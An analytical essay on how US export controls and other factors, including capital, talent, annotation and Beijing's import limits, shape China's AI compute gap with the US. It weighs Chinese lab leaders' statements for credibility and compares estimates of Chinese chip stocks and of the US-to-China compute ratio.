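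Chip bans also take time to have an effect, because chips last for years and a ban on new ones leaves the old ones running. Suppose a lab would have doubled its stock of chips every year, and a ban stops all its purchases. After one year it has half the compute it would otherwise have had, and after three years an eighth, even if no chips fail. Training and releasing a model adds further delay. The AI Frontiers essay appeared in July 2025, less than three years after the first chip controls, and Chinese labs could still legally buy weaker Nvidia chips for much of that time. The essay acknowledges that the gap in chips might grow over the following year or two.

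An event study can catch slow effects by following firms for several years, as Cao and colleagues did. In high-technology fields, the fall in patent applications did not become large and statistically significant until two years after a firm was added to the Entity List. Firms were added in different years, so the researchers could compare those listed early with those not yet listed, assuming that both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Rules that apply to the whole country don't allow this comparison, because they start for every firm at the same time. Researchers then have to choose between a short window, which misses most of the effect, and a long one, which also captures everything else that happened in those years. For Chinese AI since 2022, that includes the arrival of ChatGPT and of reasoning models.

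### Inputs that cause one another

A shortage of one input can also change the supply of another. Researchers who can't get enough chips at home may move to a lab abroad that has them, and investors may avoid a company that can't buy hardware. In these cases, part of the chip control's effect on the models passes through talent or capital, which statisticians call mediation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chip controls delay a Chinese lab by 5 months, 3 because it runs fewer experiments and 2 because some of its best people leave. Chip controls then caused 5 months of the lag and the loss of talent caused 2, but adding these to get 7 counts the departures twice. Comparing labs with equally good staff to isolate the effect of chips makes the opposite mistake. It leaves the 2 months out of the estimate even though the controls caused them.

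Cao and colleagues found an effect of this kind. The Entity List restricts sales of goods and technology, not people, but after firms were added to it, they worked less with American inventors. Patent applications fell only among firms that had worked with Americans before, so a trade restriction did most of its damage through talent. This conclusion comes from comparing exposed firms with and without earlier American partners, and it assumes that both groups would otherwise have responded to the list in the same way. That assumption is debatable, because firms with American partners probably also depended more on American technology.

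A shortage of one input can also increase another. Jin and colleagues report that after the 2022 chip controls, Chinese researchers turned more towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models. They measure this by the difference between Chinese and American paper counts, which a general boom in Chinese AI research would also increase. If the effect is real, the controls hold Chinese labs back directly but also make their researchers better at working with few chips, and the months a lab lost are the net result of the two effects. Separating these effects requires assuming that nothing unobserved influences both. An outstanding director, for instance, might help a lab get more out of its chips and also keep its best people at home.

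## What do Chinese labs say is holding them back, and how far can they be believed?

The people who run Chinese labs know things that outsiders have to estimate, such as how many chips their labs have and which experiments they gave up because they had too few. Several have said what they are short of, but they also have reasons to mislead.

The best-known statement comes from Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for it. A Chinese business outlet interviewed him in July 2024, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a translation titled *Deepseek*. When asked whether he planned to raise money, Liang said "Money has never been the problem for us" and named "bans on shipments of advanced chips" as the problem.

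Elsewhere in the same interview, Liang gave a different diagnosis. When the interviewer suggested that few Chinese companies had the capital to do research without worrying about sales, he replied that innovation in China lacked confidence and people who knew how to organise talented researchers, not capital. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with weaker model designs and training methods doubling the amount needed and learning less from the same data doubling it again.

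The two diagnoses are compatible, since one is about DeepSeek and the other about Chinese companies in general. But a lab that needs four times the compute for the same result will feel short of chips even if it has as many as its rivals, and part of that shortage comes from a lack of know-how.

### On stage in January 2026

At the AGI-Next conference, hosted by Zhipu and Tsinghua University in Beijing on 10 January 2026, a panel moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called the question dangerous. He put the chance at 20% and called even that very optimistic, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liu's CNN analysis, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*,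 gives Lin's answer as "Below 20 percent".

Lin's reasons are more useful than his estimate of the odds. He said that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He also said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's. But he did not blame the low odds on compute alone, and spoke of "many historical factors".

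The headline of Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) credits Lin with explaining "why US export controls give America edge". The article quotes him on compute, but none of the quotes mention export controls. A company can be short of compute because of American controls, but also because it has less money, its own government discourages foreign chips, or it has many customers, so reporting the shortage as an effect of the controls assumes which cause is responsible.

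Yao Shunyu, who had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought China was quite likely to produce a leader in AI. He saw obstacles in chip production, especially lithography, in the software that Chinese chips need, and in a home market where companies are less willing to pay for AI than American ones. But he thought a more important obstacle was that too few people in China are willing to take a risk on an unproven idea. Once somebody has shown that a method works, he said, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. He also thought much of the difference in research culture might be a matter of time, because OpenAI had started on this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023.

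Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told the conference that the gap with the US might still be widening. He argued that because most American models are closed, the success of Chinese open models makes China's position look better than it is. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a second account of the event, has the milder claim that the gap "may not have narrowed". Differences of this size can easily arise when remarks from a Chinese panel are quoted in English.

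### The leaked investor meeting

In 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time. According to Sinocism (2026), the round brought in more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and 10 billion from Tencent. In May, Liang spoke to investors online for almost four hours, and in July a transcript of about 34,000 Chinese characters spread across the Chinese internet.

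The transcript is unofficial, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Two reporters at China's National Business Daily, 李 and 温 (2026), wrote in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript, while DeepSeek had not answered their questions. The business site Huxiu published the full text in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (虎嗅网, 2026). It warned that software had transcribed the speech and an AI had tidied the text, without marking who was speaking. It added that names and numbers might be wrong and that it had not heard the recording.

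The gist is probably genuine, but no single word or number can be relied on. In the English version of the questions and answers in The Low Down, a newsletter, Liang discusses whether DeepSeek's coding agent can reach the level of "office" and "MIS". The speech recognition much more likely misheard Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models, than picked up a reference to DeepSeek's own training software, which is the translators' explanation. Liang's answer then makes sense, because he was fairly sure of catching up with Opus, while Mythos was only a goal. Huxiu's page also gives a figure of 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips (a count in units of Nvidia's H series) once as DeepSeek's total and once as China's, and only the first is remotely plausible.

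Sums of money are particularly unreliable in the English translation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which makes them ten times too large. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, so 50 billion is written as 500 units, which is easily mistranslated as 500 billion. The funding round was 50 billion yuan, the figure also given in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese news reports.

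With those warnings, here is what Liang apparently told investors about DeepSeek's disadvantages:

| What is scarce | What Liang said about it |
|---|---|
| Compute | The biggest gap with the US is in resources, and every other difference, including talent, can be put down to compute. |
| Capital | Even the whole 50 billion yuan would not pay for training a model as large as the largest in the world. DeepSeek can't afford as much expert annotation as American labs. |
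| Time | High-quality annotation is the main gap in the later stages of training. Neither money nor chips set the pace, and China started late. |
| Organisation | China has far too many companies building large models, which spreads its resources thin. The US has about three. |

He treated the talent shortage as temporary. He said every young industry has one, and that training enough people usually takes two or three years.

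Liang's remarks in this one meeting can therefore be quoted in support of four explanations. The press mostly chose compute. Zhang's headline, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, is typical and fairly summarizes what Liang stressed most. But his answers about annotation don't fit his claim that compute explains everything, because paying experts to write and grade examples takes hardly any chips.

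Some of the four explanations are compatible. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the transcript, Liang argues that a shortage of compute can cause a shortage of talent, because a lab with few chips runs few experiments and its researchers learn less. Compute and annotation can also both hold a lab back, since compute limits how large a model it can train and annotation limits how much it can improve the model afterwards.

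Liang's two answers about annotation are harder to reconcile. He first blamed DeepSeek's level of capital and said that good annotation costs as much in China as in the US. Two questions later, he said that annotation had little to do with capital and that China would largely solve the problem within a year. Perhaps he meant that DeepSeek couldn't afford annotation on the American scale but was already expanding as fast as it could. Or one answer may be garbled in the transcript. Neither is reliable enough to support an argument about capital.

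### Fifty billion yuan and fifty thousand chips

The claim about the largest models contains enough numbers to check. According to 李 and 温, Liang said that the world's largest model uses about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use a few tens of billions. To train one that size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, before doing any research. He said that the whole 50 billion yuan would not be enough. Dividing the money by the chips gives

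$$\frac{50\ \text{billion yuan}}{50{,}000} = 1\ \text{million yuan} \approx \$148{,}000$$

for each Nvidia chip, or a quarter of that for each Huawei one. This is a lot to pay for one Nvidia chip, even including its share of the servers, cables and buildings. Liang may have been counting the cost of running the finished model, which he also said DeepSeek couldn't afford. He may have been thinking of what a Chinese buyer has to pay for chips that Nvidia can't legally sell in China. Or one of the numbers may be wrong.

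The second possibility matters most for separating the causes. If DeepSeek can't afford the chips because export controls have raised their price, the apparent shortage of capital is partly an effect of the controls. If it couldn't afford them at American prices either, lifting the controls would not be enough for it to train such a model.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes from August 2026, adds that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. By Liang's estimate, that is 8% of what the training run would need.

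### Who gains from which answer?

In January 2026, Chinese labs had a reason to convince their own government that they needed more chips. Washington was ready to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing had not yet agreed to let Chinese companies buy it. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected the speakers at the conference of lobbying for permission to buy it. The panel's moderator ended by calling for more capital and compute. According to Liu, Beijing then gave several companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, conditional approval to buy some H200s. If the analyst was right, the speakers may have exaggerated their chip shortage, part of which Beijing was causing at the time.

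Chinese executives who want the US to lift its controls have reason to say that the controls don't work, because admitting that they hurt gives Washington an argument for keeping them. A wish to influence Washington therefore can't explain why so many executives complain about chips. It is a better reason to doubt the boast that the controls have only made Chinese labs stronger.

Labs also speak to investors, and a chip shortage is an ideal excuse for a founder whose models are behind, because it isn't his fault. Liang's claim that even differences in talent come down to compute flatters his team. Somebody who has just invested would also like to hear his forecasts that the talent shortage will pass and that the annotation problem will be over in a year.

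Patriotism can distort what Chinese labs say in either direction. They can safely blame American bans, but complaining about Chinese chips is awkward when, as Liu notes, Xi Jinping praised breakthroughs in them in his New Year address. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that China would eventually end its dependence on foreign hardware, and used phrases like "historic mission".

Support from outside the labs needs the same care. In an article by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), an expert named Zheng attributes the gap between Chinese and American AI to hardware, not software. This doesn't independently confirm what Liang said, because Zheng was judging AI as a service, by how fast it answers, how many people can use it at once and how secure and stable it is. Better hardware helps with most of that, but it doesn't follow that hardware explains why Chinese models score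 lower on difficult tasks.

Finally, a lab with restricted chips has reason to understate how many it owns, and one that relies on distillation has reason to avoid discussing data. In 2024 DeepSeek publicly admitted to having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while the analyst Dylan Patel, cited by ChinaTalk, guessed that it had more than 50,000 of the newer Hopper generation. Two years later, Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its larger rivals did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". ETO summarises a Chinese report from June 2026 that large technology companies were increasingly buying export-controlled B300s directly instead of through intermediaries.

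The shortage is still real, since nobody would take the risks described in these reports for chips they didn't need. But the reports mean that a lab's own count of its chips is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Four tests for a statement

A statement deserves more trust if the speaker is legally liable for it, if it goes against the speaker's interests, if it is detailed enough to check, and if it matches how the speaker's company spends its money.

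Legal liability is a reason to trust stock market filings more than interviews or panel discussions, which carry no formal promise of accuracy. Zhipu and MiniMax, a developer based in Shanghai, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Directors of companies that list there must take responsibility for the listing document. One such document, from July 2026 on HKEXnews, the exchange's site for company filings, includes the directors' confirmation that its contents are "accurate and complete in all material respects and not misleading or deceptive".

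The facts in a filing, such as past spending, deserve more weight than its list of risks. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but rarely for including one that doesn't, so lawyers list almost everything that might go wrong. If Zhipu or MiniMax warns shareholders that export controls could hurt its business, that is good evidence that the controls are a real concern, but poor evidence that they matter more than the other risks on the list.

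Tang had the clearest reason to keep quiet. In the week his company's shares began trading, when a founder would normally want to sound confident, he said that the gap might be widening. ChinaTalk reports that Liang was so angry about the leak of his remarks to investors that he paused a new funding round and put off DeepSeek's stock market listing again. His anger suggests that he never meant the public or either government to read the remarks, so lobbying is an unlikely motive. But it doesn't show that he was candid with the investors.

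In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the problem, but two years later he raised 50 billion yuan. Training had become more expensive in the meantime, so his remark may have been true when he made it, but it shouldn't be taken as a description of DeepSeek today. At the 2026 meeting he also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which suggests that the lab doesn't see compute as its only constraint. But a lab can't turn researchers into chips, so DeepSeek may have assigned them to labelling because that is where extra work helps most, even if chips are scarcer.

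Here is how the main statements do on all four tests:

| Statement | Legal liability | Cost to the speaker | Detail | Fit with spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2024: chip bans are the problem, not money | None | Low | Low | Good on chips, poor on money since 2026 |
| Liang, 2024: China lacks confidence and organisation | None | Some, as he criticises his own industry | Low | Hard to check |
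| Lin, 2026: customers use up most of the compute | None | Some, as it is unflattering to Alibaba | Fairly high | Plausible for a company that sells cloud services |
| Yao, 2026: too few people take risks | None | Some | Fairly low | Hard to check |
| Tang, 2026: the gap may be widening | Little | High | Low | Not applicable |
| Liang, 2026: compute explains every difference | Some, towards investors | Low, as it excuses his team | High, but from a faulty transcript | Mixed |
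| Liang, 2026: time limits annotation | Some, towards investors | Some, as it gives up the excuse of chips | Fairly high | Good |
| Risk sections in filings | High | Low | Often low | Depends on the accounts |

Lin's statement about customers is credible. It is specific, it doesn't flatter his employer, and it describes a mechanism, in which a company with too few chips serves its paying customers first and cuts back on research. Liang's remarks about annotation and noncompliant chips are also credible, and the second could only get him into trouble. Liang's claim that compute explains everything is the least credible relative to how well known it is. It is the most convenient thing he could have told investors, and his other answers undercut it.

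### When rivals agree

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent compete for the same customers and researchers, yet Liang, Lin and Yao all named compute or chip production as an obstacle. How much this agreement is worth depends on whether they had separate reasons for saying it. Suppose that a lab leader would complain about compute with a probability of 90% if it really were the binding constraint, and of 60% if it weren't, because of all the motives to exaggerate. (The numbers are invented.) One complaint then multiplies the odds that compute is binding by

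$$\frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

and three independent complaints multiply them by $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$. Someone who started at even odds would end up at 77%. But if the three share one motive, so that they would all complain or all keep quiet together, the second and third complaints add nothing, and the same person should stop at 60%.

The strongest reason for treating these statements as at least partly independent is that no single motive fits every occasion. Lobbying for the H200 could explain what Lin and Yao said in January 2026, but not what Liang told a journalist in July 2024, when Nvidia had no permission to sell that chip to China and DeepSeek was little known. Nor does it explain why he repeated the point in private in 2026. The need to reassure investors could explain the private meeting, but in 2024 he had no outside investors and said he wasn't looking for any. A wish to deflect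 blame could explain all three occasions, although Yao blamed his own profession's caution more than the chips, and Lin said that Alibaba's customers used up its compute.

The sources also agree on some details. Yao named production capacity as a main bottleneck for Chinese chips, and Liang called it the main one, according to 虎嗅网's summary. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Liu quotes, says Chinese labs that want domestic chips "can't get the volume". He attributes this partly to American restrictions on chipmaking. His is one of the few claims here that trace a shortage to a specific policy.

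The same reasoning supports explanations that have nothing to do with chips. Liang and Yao both said that Chinese labs started later than American ones. Their comments on continual learning, meaning models that keep learning after their training ends, also support each other, though less obviously. Liang considers it the next great step and says, in The Low Down's translation, that this sort of exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. Yao named it among the problems that Chinese researchers avoid because nobody knows whether they can be solved. If both are right, more chips would help Chinese labs train larger models of the present kind but do much less to help them find the next kind.

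The labs agree less about what the shortage of compute prevents. Lin said that serving customers at Alibaba takes compute away from research. Liang said that the shortage keeps DeepSeek from training larger models, but that demand rather than compute will limit what it can earn from businesses. Extra chips might therefore go into research at one company and into serving customers at another, so the same export control could affect the lag differently from lab to lab.

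## How large is the compute gap, and did export controls cause it?

In December 2026, Pilz and Khan estimated that the five leading American AI developers have about ten times as much compute as the five leading Chinese ones, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. The ratio was 8.1 to 1 when they sorted all compute by the home country of its users, and 6.2 to 1 when they compared memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data in and out of memory. About a third of the compute that Chinese users have is outside China.

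Nobody publishes a count of China's AI chips, so analysts add up four sources: legal imports, domestic production, smuggling, and rentals abroad. Because the chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100, or the B300-equivalent, which is based on the newer Nvidia B300. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100s on 8-bit arithmetic, but about 3.4 on the rating in US export rules, which also counts its faster 4-bit arithmetic. Analysts can therefore report different totals even if they agree on how many of each chip China has.

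### Counting chips from four sources

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from early 2026:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Rentals abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
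| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. This would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to very roughly 2.2 to 4 million. However, ChinaTalk trusts its total only to within an order of magnitude. A second analyst there, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing, but with errors this wide, their close agreement must be partly luck.

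Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and its rival AMD are public companies that report their sales. The chips that Nvidia designed for China went almost entirely to Chinese buyers. The older A100 sold all over the world, so China's share of those sales is less certain.

The main difficulty in counting legal imports is converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e). China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100e by arithmetic speed, because Nvidia slowed the H20's arithmetic to satisfy the 2023 rules. But the H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100, and bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can answer users. Measured by bandwidth, the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s. This is probably one reason Pilz and Khan found a smaller gap by bandwidth.

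Company reports give a fair idea of the number of domestic chips, and Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the total. Their speed in practice is less clear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of compute, but that comparison uses rated speed, which the chips may not reach in real workloads.

Satellite images can help estimate the computing capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) combined them with company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100 equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

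### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations that allege chips left the legal supply chain. The alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, mostly from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected cases. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e.

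The other method starts from the grey market inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, for a total of about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This is almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate, though the two are closer on the number of chips (466,000 and 378,000). Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models. The estimates aren't independent, because both borrow from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security.

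Customs records are another source of evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), found a discrepancy of at least $11 billion for 2026.

Such discrepancies can have innocent causes. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sends the product, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in China's figures for trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for trade with China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server that many were AI servers. This is persuasive, but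 it doesn't show how many.

If all $11 billion was spent on AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it bought about 620,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together. SemiAnalysis also says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If this is the power use of whole data centres, it corresponds to between 1.1 million H100e (if all the chips were H100s) and 1.9 million (if all were the newer B200s). Smuggling may therefore have grown a lot in 2026, or the earlier estimates may have been too low.

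Rentals are even harder to estimate, because cloud companies don't disclose their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. A few deals are public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents from a Japanese company for $1.2 billion, and about 2,300 chips of the same generation that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech uses in Indonesia. Known deals like these are a small part of ChinaTalk's million. The largest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and analysts have to guess its size.

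*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents of US compute. The upper limit counts all the compute that American labs don't rent. If press reports are accurate, the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

Chinese labs seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but almost all the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

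### Why the ratios differ

Here is how several estimates compare the two countries:

| Estimate | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Known large systems, by location | 5 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, early 2026 | The rest of the world against China, including rentals | 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by where they ended up | 7 to 1 |
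| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | All compute, by the users' home country | 8 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | The top five developers in each country | 10 to 1 |

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also uses a ratio of 9 to 1.

Much of the difference comes from when the estimates were made. ChinaTalk estimated that leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100 equivalents in total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026, though that figure uses the US export rating, so the units aren't quite the same. Most of these chips go to American companies, so a ratio from early 2026 would be out of date by December.

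Chinese secrecy also affects the estimates, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* could count only known systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats such data on China as a lower bound, so the true ratio might be smaller.

The measured gap also depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user. A chip in Johor that Oracle owns and ByteDance uses is Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by owner and leaves smuggled and rented chips out of China's total, so it would overstate the gap. It also can't compare developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

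Even so, some of the estimates are hard to reconcile. Epoch found that 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in China. If a third of Chinese compute is abroad, as Pilz and Khan estimate, Chinese users would have about 15% of the world total. That would leave 85% for everyone else, so the US could have at most 5.7 times as much as China, well short of 8.1 times. The later date may explain the difference, or the two studies may rate Chinese chips differently.

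The estimated gap between the top developers is wider than the gap between the countries, but the difference may not be real, because the interval for developers, 6 to 18, easily includes the country ratio of 8.1. If it is real, it would fit Liang's complaint that China spreads its resources over too many companies. A ratio between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1 seems a reasonable summary for late 2026.

### Chips, tools and rentals

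The controls on finished chips, chipmaking tools and rentals affect the gap in different ways.

The ban on finished chips directly limits what Chinese companies can buy. Without it, they could have ordered the same Nvidia chips as American companies. Chinese companies clearly prefer Nvidia's chips. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia despite years of restrictions.

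The controls on chipmaking tools limit how far China can replace the chips it can't import. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia will use for its next chips.

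The tighter limit now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. In 2025 Huawei's leading chip used processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Because of the stockpile, restrictions on chipmaking limited Chinese compute less in 2024 and 2025 than they are likely to from now on.

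Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of Huawei's output from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The range for 2026 is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1% to 2% of American production. At 3.4 H100s per B300, the upper end is about 540,000 H100e, well below Epoch's 880,000. Epoch's and IFP's figures for American production are close, so their estimates differ mainly on Huawei's output.

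CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed, as a very aggressive case, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, and Epoch now thinks Huawei did make that many. The paper's conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output grew so quickly. CFR calculated that even if Huawei's output increased a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

The tool controls did not cause all of this weakness, since TSMC was years ahead of SMIC before any of them took effect, and China's memory makers also started far behind. The weakness would matter little to Chinese AI labs if they could buy from Nvidia, so the tool controls hurt the labs a lot only because the ban on finished chips is also in force. The two controls reinforce each other, as in the earlier example with two levers.

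The rental rule is too new to explain the gap, and rentals had narrowed the gap before the rule arrived. If Chinese companies lost all their foreign compute and everyone else's use stayed the same, a ratio of 8.1 to 1 would rise to about 12 to 1. They probably won't lose all of it because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the US and use it from abroad. But the effects started quickly. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre owners there with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their chips.

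### The case for money

American companies also spend far more. Stanford's AI Index put American private investment in AI at 23 times the Chinese figure, which was $12.4 billion in 2025, according to *AI Race 2026* (Tripathi, 2026). But private investment mostly measures money going into young companies. It leaves out state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits, both of which matter a great deal in China.

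Capital spending by the largest companies is a better guide, since they buy most of the chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of $160 billion for each of the four American companies, a ratio of about 9 to 1.

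China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The gaps in spending and revenue are therefore about as large as the gap in compute, so money alone might seem to explain the compute gap, even without export controls.

But spending also depends on what is for sale. Alibaba might have planned to spend $100 billion if it could have bought the latest Nvidia chips. A company without enough chips also can't serve as many customers, so it earns less. Brookings blames both export controls and limited capital for the shortage of compute, especially at start-ups, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

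The Treasury's limits on American investment explain very little of the gap, and they don't stop Alibaba or Tencent from spending their own profits. They matter more for start-ups that would otherwise raise money in California, but there is no good estimate of how much.

### What did Chinese companies buy when they could?

If money is the constraint, allowing sales should make little difference, because companies can't afford more chips. If supply is the constraint, orders should jump as soon as sales become legal. There have been four periods when Chinese companies could legally buy useful Nvidia chips:

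| Period | American rule | Chinese purchases or orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | No general limit | 198,000 A100s (62,000 H100e) |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 allowed | 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s (155,000 H100e) |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 allowed | 1.5 million H20s (224,000 H100e) |
| Since January 2026 | H200 allowed case by case | Orders unclear, as Beijing held back some 600,000 chips |

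Chip purchases before the controls offer some support for the capital explanation. Chinese companies could buy as many A100s as they liked, but they bought few by today's standards. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built two AI data centres for about $180 million. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China, all large technology companies, had as many chips. But ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and American companies were also spending very little compared with today, so the low sales show a lack of interest at least as much as a lack of money.

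In the H800 period, Chinese companies bought two and a half times as much compute in one year as in the previous two. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed and differed mainly in how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so the controls did little to limit what a single chip could do. ChatGPT had just raised demand for AI chips worldwide, and Nvidia couldn't meet it. Some buyers were probably also stocking up ahead of further controls. The purchases show that Chinese companies had money to spend, but not how much they would have bought if supply had kept up.

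The H20 is a stronger test, because it was a poor chip for training and Chinese companies bought it anyway. They imported almost $18 billion worth before the ban in April 2025, or about $12,000 a chip, according to Epoch AI. Per H100e, this is about $80,000. The H100s in two of Epoch's smuggling cases had a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 each. Chinese buyers thus paid roughly three times as much for the same arithmetic. (For serving users they got a better deal, thanks to the H20's memory bandwidth, which is why this doesn't prove that they were desperate for training chips.)

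According to IFP, three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, though Nvidia may have delivered some of these before the ban. The orders for this single weakened chip exceeded the $12.4 billion in total private investment that the AI Index recorded in China in 2025. The AI Index figure is therefore almost useless for judging what the largest companies, at least, can afford.

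### Beijing holds chips back too

In July 2025, Washington agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, but they didn't recover because Beijing restricted imports. Beijing later held back about 600,000 H200s as well.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips equal about 600,000 H100e. This is more than all the foreign compute in ChinaTalk's count of legal imports. Adding it to the 2.8 million total would raise Chinese compute by about a fifth and reduce an 8.1-to-1 ratio to about 6.7 to 1. The effect would be smaller now, because China has acquired more chips since that count.

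Beijing's import limits caused this part of the gap, rather than the American rules in force in 2026, since Washington was willing to license the chips. But Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips partly because the US has shown that it can cut off Nvidia's. If the US had never imposed controls, Beijing might have had no reason to limit imports. The limits are therefore partly an indirect effect of the earlier controls, though removing the controls today wouldn't necessarily end the limits.

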